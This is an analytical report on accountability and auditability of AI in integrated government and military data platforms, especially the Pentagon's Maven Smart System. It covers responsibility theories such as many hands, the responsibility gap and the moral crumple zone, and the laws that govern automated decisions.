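# Accountability and auditability of AI in integrated government and military data platforms

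## What integrated data platforms are and what accountability asks of them

An integrated data platform is software that combines data from many separate systems into one store or view shared by many users and programs. Governments use them to run hospitals, vet people and investigate crime. Armed forces use them to track their own and enemy units and to choose targets. Many of these platforms now use AI at several points. For example, one model matches records that seem to concern the same person, another finds vehicles in satellite images, a third ranks cases, and a language model drafts the summary that an official reads before acting.

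That official usually makes the formal decision, so the platform is a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends but does not decide. The official is formally responsible for the result, but may have seen only the last of five or six outputs, each based on the one before it. If the result causes harm, an outside body has to find out what happened at every step before it can hold anyone to account.

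### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the main AI-enabled platform for intelligence and targeting at the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. The system's history begins before its use of AI. According to Lawfare, in the years after 2001 American analysts kept the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel tables and drew the links between people in PowerPoint. In 2011 Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, helped bring in software from the data company Palantir for the war in Afghanistan. The software joined data from different sources and, without machine learning, showed at one point that US forces had raided a single location at least 20 times.

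Six years later Cukor took charge of a new Pentagon team to bring machine learning into military operations, in work that became known as Project Maven. The team began with drone video, using models to go through the footage and flag whatever deserved a look. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching this video. The team did not expect the models to be very good at first. One member told Breaking Defense (2018) that an airman could start with "an 80 percent capability" and a good user guide, and that retraining would begin on day one. The design therefore had to accept frequent upgrades from many suppliers.

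Better detection was of little use to analysts who, in Stanley's words, were "swiveling between eight disconnected screens", and the platform was meant to solve that problem. Google had left the project in 2018 after employee protests, and Palantir, which replaced it, became the main industrial partner. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Stanley saying in March 2026 that one system now did what had taken "about eight or nine systems". By September his figure was "six, eight, ten", according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). The number presumably varies between headquarters.

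### The layers, from source to action

Any platform draws on source systems, such as databases and sensor feeds, each usually with its own owner, its own format and a purpose unrelated to the platform. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, fed Maven from 179 distinct sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. The data includes drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, but outsiders know less about which systems supply it than about how many there are. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that when Palantir won a $480 million contract to extend Maven in 2024, its head of defence growth declined to say which military assets the system was connected to.

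Interfaces bring data into the platform by copying records on a schedule or carrying a live feed, and they translate the source's format into the platform's. In slides published by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2024), Central Command lists this step, "heterogeneous bulk ingest", as a feature of both Maven and Advana, the Pentagon's repository for management and operational data. New connections can be made quickly. Stanley reports that his teams met requests from Central Command for commercial data in under 24 hours. He also mentions two-way sharing for some logistics and personnel data. A two-way link can carry errors back to the source as easily as corrections.

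The next part is the shared data model, which defines what kinds of thing the platform records (a person, a vehicle, a unit, a place) and when two records refer to the same one. The US military used to struggle to see where its own forces were because the position data came from several sources. A Palantir manager told Albon that Maven combines those sources on one map. Two position reports 300 metres apart could come from one company of soldiers on the move or from two, and whoever wrote the matching rule made that judgement before either report arrived.

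The AI components that use this shared data are models that each do one task. Maven's computer-vision models find and label possible targets in satellite and drone images, and the user's screen shows a yellow box around each target. The platform has many such models. According to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, any one of them may process the image after a satellite pass, and the whole staff receives the result in real time. False detections can also spread through a headquarters this quickly.

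Language models came later and work partly from the vision models' output. Analysts can use them to ask questions in ordinary English, search uploaded documents and request possible courses of action. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that they can also take in thousands of computer-vision detections and look for patterns over time. CSIS also lists Maven Logic, a tool that lets users build their own functions on a language model without writing code. Anthropic's Claude did the language work, but Palantir's technology chief said in October 2026 that it had "already been replaced" (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

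Users see all this as a map. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the Army and its contractors developed Maven, explains that the software restricts data and adjusts the display according to each user's role and clearance. This allows allied officers to work on the same platform as Americans. It also means that two people looking at the same object on the map can see different amounts of the underlying data, and the person who approves a strike may not be the one who sees the most.

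In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the last step is to act on the information without leaving the platform. A user picks a target that the AI has detected, compares the available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the effect. An algorithm can propose and rank the options. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports a more direct link to the weapon. Palantir representatives told Rozouvan of a case in which the software sent a message straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. A company manager added that a human stays in the loop and that the armed force decides how much to automate, within the law. This is a supplier's account of what its product can do, and it does not establish that US forces use Maven that way.

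### How far it has spread, and who runs it

Maven's user base has grown fast. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS, and a senior Pentagon official gave figures of about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Its uses have also expanded to logistics, readiness, supply and budgeting, which Stanley calls the "horizontal integration" of data across the department's directorates (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The Army is meanwhile building a separate battlefield platform, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). Training has had to catch up with Maven's growth, and now includes a standard eight-hour course for operators and another that teaches staff to build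 their own tools on the platform (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*).

Nearly all the published measures of Maven's performance concern speed or staffing. Probasco found that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, matched the output of the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people, while the earlier cell had used more than 2,000. Army leaders want firing units to make a thousand decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 worked at that rate and each decision needed only one person, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Stanley said at the conference Harper covered that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. In his written statement, he describes the time saved in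 targeting as "days into seconds" in one place and "weeks to hours" in another, perhaps referring to different parts of the process.

None of these sources gives an error rate. CSIS asserts that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or judgement, but offers no accuracy figures to support this. Someone examining a single strike, such as the one that hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab, cannot use a rate of 340 targets a day to establish how a particular target was selected.

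Maven also has no single builder who could answer questions about it. Probasco counted at least 21 companies working on it, and people she interviewed put the number as high as 70. A contractor called ECS Federal acted as integrator, the firm that joins components from several suppliers into one platform, and it added or dropped companies in 90-day development cycles. Sometimes several suppliers provided vision algorithms for the same task, and soldiers switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. This is sensible engineering, and the soldiers' readiness to distrust a model is reassuring, but the set of components behind a detection in March may no longer be in use by July.

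Oversight of Project Maven has also changed hands. The project began under the Pentagon's intelligence chief. In 2022 responsibility was split between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handled the vision models, and the CDAO, which paid for the platform's licences. In March 2026 the deputy secretary ordered that the CDAO alone oversee the platform. The CDAO has since become the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm in November 2026 who directed the Maven programme, which a former Pentagon official told her was not a minor detail.

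Civil platforms have much the same layers. The NHS Federated Data Platform, which England's health service bought in 2023 from a group of companies led by Palantir, joins hospital data on waiting lists, operating theatres and discharges. Each hospital trust keeps its own section and remains the legal controller of its records, so the sources have clearer owners than Maven's appear to. Civil and military platforms differ more in the people they affect than in their software. For example, a patient who drops off a waiting list can notice, complain and ask for the file.

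### Accountability needs someone to answer to

Complaining and asking for a file are first steps towards accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than that of officials, who often use the word for openness or good conduct in general.

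Each part of Bovens's definition of accountability excludes something. A press release is not an account in this sense, because it gives nobody a chance to question the issuer. Consultation before a system goes live does not count, because accountability concerns past conduct. Transparency is necessary but not sufficient, since a ministry can publish everything without any particular body examining its conduct. Some scholars think that reporting and debate suffice, but Bovens requires at least the possibility of a sanction, though the forum need not impose it itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

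Stanley's testimony passes this test because an official explained his programme to a congressional subcommittee that could question him, and Congress votes the programme's funding. But he accounted only for the programme's pace and size. A forum can hold someone to account for one strike, or one wrongly flagged person, only if it knows the event occurred and can identify what a particular actor did. On this view, the missing name of Maven's director matters less than it first seems, because an office can be an actor too. It matters a good deal, though, if the office blames a supplier, a source database or the officer who took the final action.

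### Logs, provenance and audits

A forum needs to reconstruct conduct before it can judge it. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, for whom accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" as well as applying standards and sanctions. Auditability matters because, on a platform, those facts are inside the software. A system is auditable if someone other than its operator can establish what it did and test that against a standard. If the system kept too few records, even an operator who is willing to explain a result may be unable to.

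Suppose Maven draws a yellow box around a truck that turns out to have been an ambulance. A log, which is a time-stamped record of events, might show that the detection appeared at 14:02, an analyst opened it at 14:05 and she confirmed it twenty seconds later. An investigator can learn from the log who acted and when, but not whether the image was recent.

Provenance, which engineers also call data lineage, is the record of where a piece of data came from and what was done to it. Here it would identify the satellite, the time of the image, the version of the vision model and any older report the platform had attached to the same vehicle. With provenance alone, the investigator could trace how the label arose but could not tell whether anybody had looked at it.

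An audit examines a system or its records against stated criteria. An auditor might draw 500 confirmed boxes from one month, compare them with better images, and check whether the error rate stays under the limit in the contract. This requires the log, the provenance, and the limit. If nobody set an acceptable error rate, the auditor can describe what the system did but has no standard for judging whether it failed. A 90-day development cycle also makes audits harder, because the model that mistook the ambulance may be three or four versions back by the time the audit starts.

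### A refusal at the gate

The following case is invented, and it is smaller and easier to follow than an air strike. An electrician contracted for a week's work at a military base arrives at the gate, and six things have already happened by the time the guard turns him away.

1. A civil agency holds a record of a weapons charge against another man with the same name. A court dropped the charge two years ago, and the agency never updated the record.
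2. An interface copies the record into the base's security platform overnight. The copy carries the date of the import and omits the date of the charge.
3. A matching model compares names, birth years and addresses, and merges the record with the contractor's file. The match score only just clears the threshold.
4. A second model scores the merged file for risk and places it near the top of the day's list.
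5. A language model summarises the file in four sentences. One of them mentions a weapons charge, and none mentions the merge.
6. An officer with sixty files to clear before noon reads the summary and approves the refusal.

The agency has never heard of the contractor and may not know that the base uses its data. The supplier of the matching model can show that the model's error rate is within the contract's limit. The risk model correctly scored the file it received, and the summary accurately reflected that file. The officer read what was on the screen and had the authority to refuse. If any one of the six steps had gone differently, the contractor might well be at work. He will start with the officer, whose name is on the refusal notice, but it is unclear where the decision to keep him out was made.

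## Theories of how responsibility spreads across many people and components

The electrician had difficulty finding whom to blame. Political theorists studied this problem in ordinary bureaucracies long before officials had matching models to rely on. Philosophers and lawyers have since extended their arguments to machines that learn and to suppliers who cannot see one another's work. They disagree mostly about who could have known that something was wrong and who could have done anything about it.

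### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980. He argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming either the person at the top of the hierarchy or the whole organisation. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) explains that if only the organisation is held responsible, its members are all equally guilty or all go free, whatever each of them did.

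Thompson prefers to judge individuals by two tests: whether their act or omission helped to produce the outcome (the causal test), and whether they acted without ignorance or compulsion (the volitional test). He rejects an official's excuse that someone else would have done the same, because everyone in the office could use it and nobody would be responsible. He accepts ignorance as a manager's excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. A manager need not have foreseen a subordinate's particular mistake to be responsible for it, as long as mistakes of that kind were likely.

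The officer at the gate helped cause the refusal. She did not know about the merged records, so her responsibility depends on whether she should have known. If she has to clear sixty files in four hours, she has four minutes for each. If one click would have shown her the merge, her ignorance looks careless. If the screen offered no such click, whoever set the quota has more to justify, since it was predictable that a hurried officer would miss things. Thompson also advises describing the outcome narrowly. The refusal had six contributors, but perhaps only two people were involved in an import that dropped the date of the charge.

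He admits that the method has limits. People who know about a defect may lack the power to fix it, and those with the power may not know about it, though he adds that they usually should know. The individual faults, even added together, can also be much smaller than the harm. He proposes making named people responsible for monitoring how the organisation fits together, so that they answer for weaknesses they fail to correct. These overseers need to be independent and to know the organisation well, but these requirements are hard to meet together because inside knowledge tends to come from friends in the organisation.

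Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, uses the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a warning. The commissioners chose not to blame individuals and wrote sentences such as "information was not shared", from which a reformer cannot tell which office to change.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing. As *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) recounts, she pointed out that groups build computer systems, often with components written by others. She listed many hands as one of four barriers to accountability, along with bugs, the temptation to blame the computer, and vendors' practice of owning software while disclaiming liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits the four barriers for machine learning and finds societies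 just as vulnerable as before, with more at stake. All four could arise at the gate, where the supplier might call the false match a known limitation and point to its contract, and the officer might say that the system flagged the man.

### The responsibility gap

In a case of many hands, the necessary knowledge exists, though it is scattered. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that with learning machines, nobody may have it. *The responsibility gap* starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do. Machines normally fit this view because the manual describes what a device will do. An operator who follows the manual takes over control, and therefore responsibility, from the manufacturer. If a man burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible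 because candles are not supposed to explode.

A machine that changes its own rules after delivery upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that has learned a building's traffic and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and nobody in the building had instructed it to leave him there. A machine that learns by trial and error must make some errors, and Matthias denies that a high success rate, such as 97 per cent of lifts running close to their best performance, settles who is responsible for them.

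The lift rewrites itself in use, so it is an imperfect comparison for a platform whose matching model changes only when the supplier issues a new version, which the supplier can test first. Matthias's argument about supervision fits better. He says that people cannot supervise a machine that has more information than they have or works too fast for them. The matching model may have compared thousands of records, while the officer saw one result. Matthias also considers having an expert check every output, and replies that anyone with enough experts would not need the machine. Checking every result this way would defeat the base's purpose in buying the platform, which was to let one officer clear sixty files in a morning.

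Nearly twenty years later, Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. This is hard to reconcile with a gap in the strict sense, because it implies that somebody has the power to act.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers may have warned the buyer that it could attack the wrong targets, and they cannot control what it learns. The commander sent it out but did not choose the target, so an army that held the commander responsible anyway would be treating that officer unjustly. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for each death, and he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

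Unlike Sparrow's aircraft, a vision model that draws yellow boxes around trucks has no goals or reasons of its own. He accepts that existing weapons are more like long-range artillery, where whoever gives the order to fire also accepts the risk that a shell lands in the wrong place. In a short passage that applies much more widely, Sparrow describes a cockpit display that combines data from radar and other sensors and shows the pilot moving icons, marked as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision, but relies on an earlier one that software made. Sparrow doubts that the pilot is still responsible for the result if the icon is wrong. He does not resolve the question, but almost everyone who uses an integrated platform is in the pilot's position.

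### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish observed that blame for an accident involving an automated system tends to fall on the nearest person, usually an operator with only limited control over what the system did. She calls the operator a "moral crumple zone" because he or she absorbs the blame and protects the system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. The people who designed the system or decided to use it had more control over it but were further from the accident. Elish's concern that someone is blamed unfairly can apply to the same case as Matthias's concern that nobody can fairly be blamed.

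An essay on AIhub adds that operators do a great deal of daily work correcting the system's mistakes, while the organisation credits the machine with the resulting reliability. If the officer at the gate quietly rejects three false matches every morning, the platform's record looks better than it should, and a false match she misses looks like her own lapse.

Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2022), in *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* ("Who is to blame when algorithms err?"), address a similar worry with a rule for employers that the responsibility assigned to people must never exceed their practical power to decide. Staff cannot bear final responsibility for a system's results if they may not overrule it or get it changed, or if their employer orders them to use it without equipping them to question the model and its data. The gate officer had the formal power to let the electrician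 in but no means of questioning the match, so under this rule her signature is not enough to give her final responsibility.

### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues define an algorithmic supply chain as a set of organisations linked by flows of data, each controlling part of the system and usually none controlling all of it. The accountability horizon is the point beyond which an organisation cannot see the rest of the chain. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with in turn, but little beyond that. For example, a developer may not know what customers use its model for, and the customers may not know how it was trained.

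The chain may also differ each time it runs, so the full list of participants may be clear only afterwards. For example, a face detected in a video can trigger a separate recognition service, whose result triggers a third system that raises an alert. Suppliers may therefore not know which records to keep, because they don't know who might later ask them for an account.

Language models add a layer that is particularly hard to see. Each organisation in the chain can add a system prompt, standing instructions the model receives before the user's question. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation can see only its own prompt. The model's developer, the platform's supplier and the base might each have told the summariser what to leave out, without knowing about the others' instructions.

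Tracing a bad result back to its cause is also difficult. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) observes that one model's output often becomes another's input, and that different inputs can produce the same output. The electrician's high risk score could equally have come from a real conviction of his own, and nobody could tell the difference from the score alone.

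In the online law journal Jotwell, a review of Cobbe's paper notes that most proposed rules assume one party has the power to control the system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) adds that regulators also expect this party to know the risks. It may not, because suppliers withhold information for commercial reasons or do not realise they have created a risk. Some risks arise from the way the parts interact and appear only in use. Fuller disclosure would help where suppliers withhold information, but not much where risks arise from interaction, because no supplier has anything to disclose.

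AI supply chains involve many organisations. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace links among about 9,700 of them, but leaves out private deals. Secret military contracts are presumably even harder to trace. Cobbe and colleagues mostly have in mind commercial cloud services, where a small customer must accept the provider's standard terms. A defence ministry, by contrast, has more bargaining power, and Maven's integrator chose which companies' components went into the platform. How much of the supply chain such a buyer can see depends partly on what it asked for.

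### When every component meets its target

Cobbe and colleagues warn that statistical guarantees for separate systems may not hold when those systems are combined. Suppose the five steps before the officer (the stored record, the import, the match, the score and the summary) are automated and each is right in 98 per cent of cases. The chance that all five are right is 0.98^5 = 0.904, so about 96 files in every 1,000 contain at least one error. If the officer catches half of these, about 48 remain, and an officer who handles sixty files in a morning lets through about three flawed ones. For the whole chain to be right 98 per cent of the time, each step would have to be right 99.6 per cent of the time, with a fifth as many errors.

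The calculation assumes that a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at another, and that no error cancels another. If the summariser sometimes flagged a bad match, fewer flawed files would reach the officer. "Right" here means right for the input received, so a risk model that correctly scores a wrongly merged file counts as right. Suppliers have good reason to prefer this definition. The officer's 50 per cent is an illustration, and experiments on human reviewers are a better guide to the real figure.

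If errors really were independent, only one step would have failed in about 92 of the 96 flawed files. An investigator with good records could identify that step and the party responsible for it, but that party would still have met the terms of its contract.

The electrician's file has at least three faults: an outdated record, a false match and a summary that left out the merge. If errors were independent, fewer than one file in 10,000 would have three or more. In practice, errors are likely to cluster. People with common names are more likely to be falsely matched in every search, and two models trained on the same data may fail on the same cases. In the table, every step is 98 per cent accurate, and only the overlap between errors and the number of flawed files the officer catches change.

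| How the errors fall | Flawed files per 1,000 | Left if the officer catches half | Left if she catches one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the same files | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Independently | 96 | 48 | 86 |
| Never two on the same file | 100 | 50 | 90 |

When errors cluster in the same files, fewer files are flawed, but those files are harder to catch because the wrong outputs are consistent with one another and the officer sees no contradiction. The same people may also be harmed each time. The officer's own errors affect the total more than any overlap between the machines' errors would suggest. If she judges a file only by the summary, she will miss most of what the summariser missed, and the result moves towards the right-hand column.

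Ranking makes her task harder still, because a false link to a weapons charge raises a file's risk score and moves it up the list. Her sixty files probably contain this kind of error at a higher rate than the list as a whole.

### Who decides what appears on the screen

So far the officer's approval has counted as the last chance to catch a mistake. *Epistemic Delegation* (2026), a Small Wars Journal essay by the security studies student Yilma Makonnen, raises a problem that occurs before that approval. Military decisions rest on maps, feeds and recommendations that private firms increasingly help to produce. Makonnen argues that a firm which selects and ranks this information has already shaped the decision, even if it never authorises anything. He calls this epistemic delegation, meaning that a state hands over part of the work of knowing what is going on.

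He describes four ways this happens. The platform determines what commanders can see by filtering information. It makes some threats and options look more urgent than others. Outsiders cannot easily inspect how it does either of these things. Users also come to depend on it, which makes governments reluctant to restrict or replace it. On this account, the commander knows what the platform shows, the firm knows more about how its software produced that information, and a parliament or auditor may know only that a strike took place.

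The gate officer was in a similar position. She could have disagreed with anything in the summary, but she could hardly object to it leaving out that the charge had been dropped, because she didn't know it had been. A dangerous visitor near the bottom of the list would have benefited instead, because nobody would have opened his file.

Makonnen draws on published accounts of Palantir's software in Ukraine but does not identify a decision that a different display would have changed. His argument is older than the term, since Sparrow's 2007 example of a pilot raised the same difficulty. He concludes that responsibility becomes "harder to locate" but does not disappear, and he accepts that a platform may keep better records than the scattered processes it replaces.

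### The case against a gap

Several philosophers think that claims of a responsibility gap are mistaken or exaggerated. Daniel Tigard argues that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology, as it has to other changes. Peter Königs asks those who believe in gaps to specify exactly when one occurs and explain why it matters. Others think there are too many responsible parties, because designers, buyers and users have all contributed. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument as incoherent because the argument requires a machine that makes real decisions but bears no responsibility for them. If the machine does not really decide, people make the decisions.

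The simpler military view is that the commander who approves an action answers for everything that follows. Sparrow himself reports that armed forces prefer this approach for existing weapons. It fits existing practice, since commanders have always acted on intelligence they did not collect and fired shells they could not steer. Naming one person in advance also prevents people from shifting blame to one another and gives commanders a strong reason to distrust untested tools. The legal doctrine of command responsibility is narrower and has its own conditions.

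Two philosophical proposals support parts of this view. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person could accept responsibility in advance, in exchange for holding a prestigious office, even for machine actions they could not predict. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, assigns responsibility across the whole chain of command, which already divides it among several people. Under his proposal, superiors can be blamed if they decided when and how their subordinates could use a machine.

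A commander might approve a strike on a warehouse because the screen shows military trucks in its yard, with today's date. The interface has made the same kind of mistake as at the gate and is showing the date of the import. The trucks left months ago, and civilians now use the building. The commander could not have seen the fault, because every officer in the headquarters sees the same date and nothing on the screen suggests that it is wrong.

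Under the simple military rule, the commander is accountable. When an inquiry asks why he approved the strike, he can only say, truthfully, that he saw trucks dated today. Punishing him does not explain why the date was wrong, and his successor will see the same false dates. Thompson observes that leaders who ceremonially "take responsibility" usually suffer little, at least in political organisations, and that the search for others responsible often stops there. If this commander does suffer, Sparrow's complaint about unfairness applies. The rule might still make other commanders more careful, but care would not have shown this one the real date, and a field commander cannot change a supplier's interface. The incentive would work better on the officials who bought the platform, because they could have insisted on a test.

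The view that there is no responsibility gap fits this case better. The engineers who wrote the interface knew what the date field contained, but perhaps not that anyone would use it to choose targets. The targeting staff knew that old images are dangerous, but not that the field was wrong. No single person knew both facts. By Thompson's standard, however, a competent official who joins hundreds of sources should expect some of the dates to be wrong. The office that accepted the interface without checking them was probably negligent, and so to blame. A strict gap would remain only for faults that nobody could reasonably have expected.

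An inquiry might not be able to find that office. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps that the single term "responsibility gap" tends to hide, including a culpability gap, where nobody deserves blame, and a public accountability gap, where citizens cannot get an explanation from officials. The warehouse case may well have only the second, and arguing that someone deserves blame does not close it. The accountability gap also suggests an answer to Königs, who asks why a gap should trouble anyone. Sparrow holds that people are entitled to know why their relatives died, and the commander's honest answer does not tell them.

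Thompson's proposal for named overseers would divide the responsibility in this case. The commander would answer for what he approved on the information he had, including whether he asked how old the image was. Someone else, appointed before the first strike, would answer for whether the screen showed the image's correct date.

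## What the law counts as a decision and whom it holds responsible

The law seldom divides responsibility in this way. Most rules on automated decisions assume that an identifiable person or office made a single decision, and that the person affected learns of it and can take it to a body with the power to review it. A parking fine meets these conditions, but the refusal at the gate resulted from six steps, and the electrician saw only the last.

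### Which step is the decision

The best-known rule, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Police forces come under the separate Law Enforcement Directive, whose article on automated decisions also contains the word "solely".

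The word "solely" seems to exclude the gate decision, because an officer read the summary and approved the refusal. To prevent organisations from escaping Article 22 by adding a token human, guidelines from European data protection authorities require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result. The officer had the authority, but it is debatable whether four minutes and a four-sentence summary gave her a real chance to use it.

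The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) found another way to avoid the problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a credit case usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked what the information was based on, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. A German court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

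The CJEU held that SCHUFA's credit score could itself count as a decision. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. The score also affected the applicant significantly, because lenders drew "strongly" on it, and the German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender could not give one because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the first time the court had interpreted Article 22. In a second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that a company relying on trade secrecy must show the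 disputed material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

The SCHUFA reasoning would help the electrician only in part, even if the GDPR applied to the base. If the base turns away nearly everyone with a high risk score, the score plays the same role as SCHUFA's. If officers let half of those people in, the score merely informs the decision, even though it was just as wrong about him. He would need the base's figures to know which is true. The error also began earlier, in the match. A court could extend the reasoning and treat the match as the decision because the score depended on it, but SCHUFA concerned one score passing from one organisation to another, and a platform may perform thousands of matches a day. Even if the score counts as a decision, Parliament can pass a law authorising a public body to make such decisions, as long as the law gives people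 safeguards such as human intervention and a right to challenge the result.

In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on police data analysis without needing to identify a decision. The case concerned laws in Hamburg and in Hesse, where the police use Palantir software. The judges reasoned that joining existing police records can produce new knowledge about a person, and that this intrudes on privacy separately from the original data collection. How serious the intrusion is depends on the kinds and amount of data and on the method of analysis. A legislature must therefore limit the data and methods, or allow the analysis only when an identifiable danger threatens especially important interests. The court asked for special safeguards for self-learning systems, partly because people may be unable to follow how they reach a result. It struck down Hamburg's provision and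 let Hesse keep its own, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023.

This approach suits a platform better than Article 22 does, because the legal control applies when the police run the analysis, whatever an officer later does with the result. It would cover the false match at the gate if the police had made it. But it gives little guidance on who should answer for a particular error, and the case concerned crime prevention by police, not the armed forces.

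More recent rules avoid the word "solely" but still distinguish a final decision from the steps before it. The EU's AI Act classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including many in policing, migration and public benefits. It exempts a listed system from that classification if the system performs only a "narrow procedural task" or prepares for a later assessment, unless it profiles people. The supplier of a matching model could argue that its product is only preparatory.

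The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety, whether or not a human oversees that decision. Agencies must test such AI before use, assess its impact, monitor it and, where appropriate, let people appeal to a human. The risk score at the gate might well meet this definition, but the match might not, because it is two steps removed from the refusal.

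M-25-21 does not cover national security systems. Federal law defines these to include systems for intelligence and military command, but not those for routine business such as payroll and logistics. Maven now does both kinds of work, so a spare-parts order and an air strike prepared on the same platform could come under different rules. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump ordered a separate policy for national security systems, which was due within 90 days and is meant to match M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". The memorandum also cancelled its 2024 predecessor and the attached guidance, which had required agencies to keep an inventory of their high-impact uses. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil liberties group EPIC objected that the new memorandum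 only pays "lip service" to constitutional rights.

### Who made the decision

Data protection law holds the controller responsible, meaning the organisation that determines why and how to process personal data. The controller must also be able to demonstrate that it followed the rules. Under the GDPR, an agency cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the company that built its matching model. Reed and colleagues note that where AI only analyses and presents information, regulators likewise hold the organisation using it responsible and expect it to stop its staff from approving the results without checking them. Reed and colleagues would keep that organisation as the main responsible party but also give developers and integrators duties in proportion to what each contributed, knew and could control.

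American law, by contrast, can protect military suppliers from liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew of. The case concerned a helicopter's escape hatch, but if courts applied the rule to software, the supplier of the matching model could avoid liability by showing that the model's error rate was within the contract's limit. That would leave the government as the party to sue, and it has broad immunities of its own.

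The law of war places duties on individuals. Under Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, anyone who plans an attack or orders it must take every feasible step to check that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's law of war manual also requires feasible precautions. Because the duty covers planners as well as the person who gives the order, it can apply to earlier steps in the process than Article 22 of the GDPR does. It is less clear that an official who maintains a database of buildings with no particular attack in mind counts as planning one.

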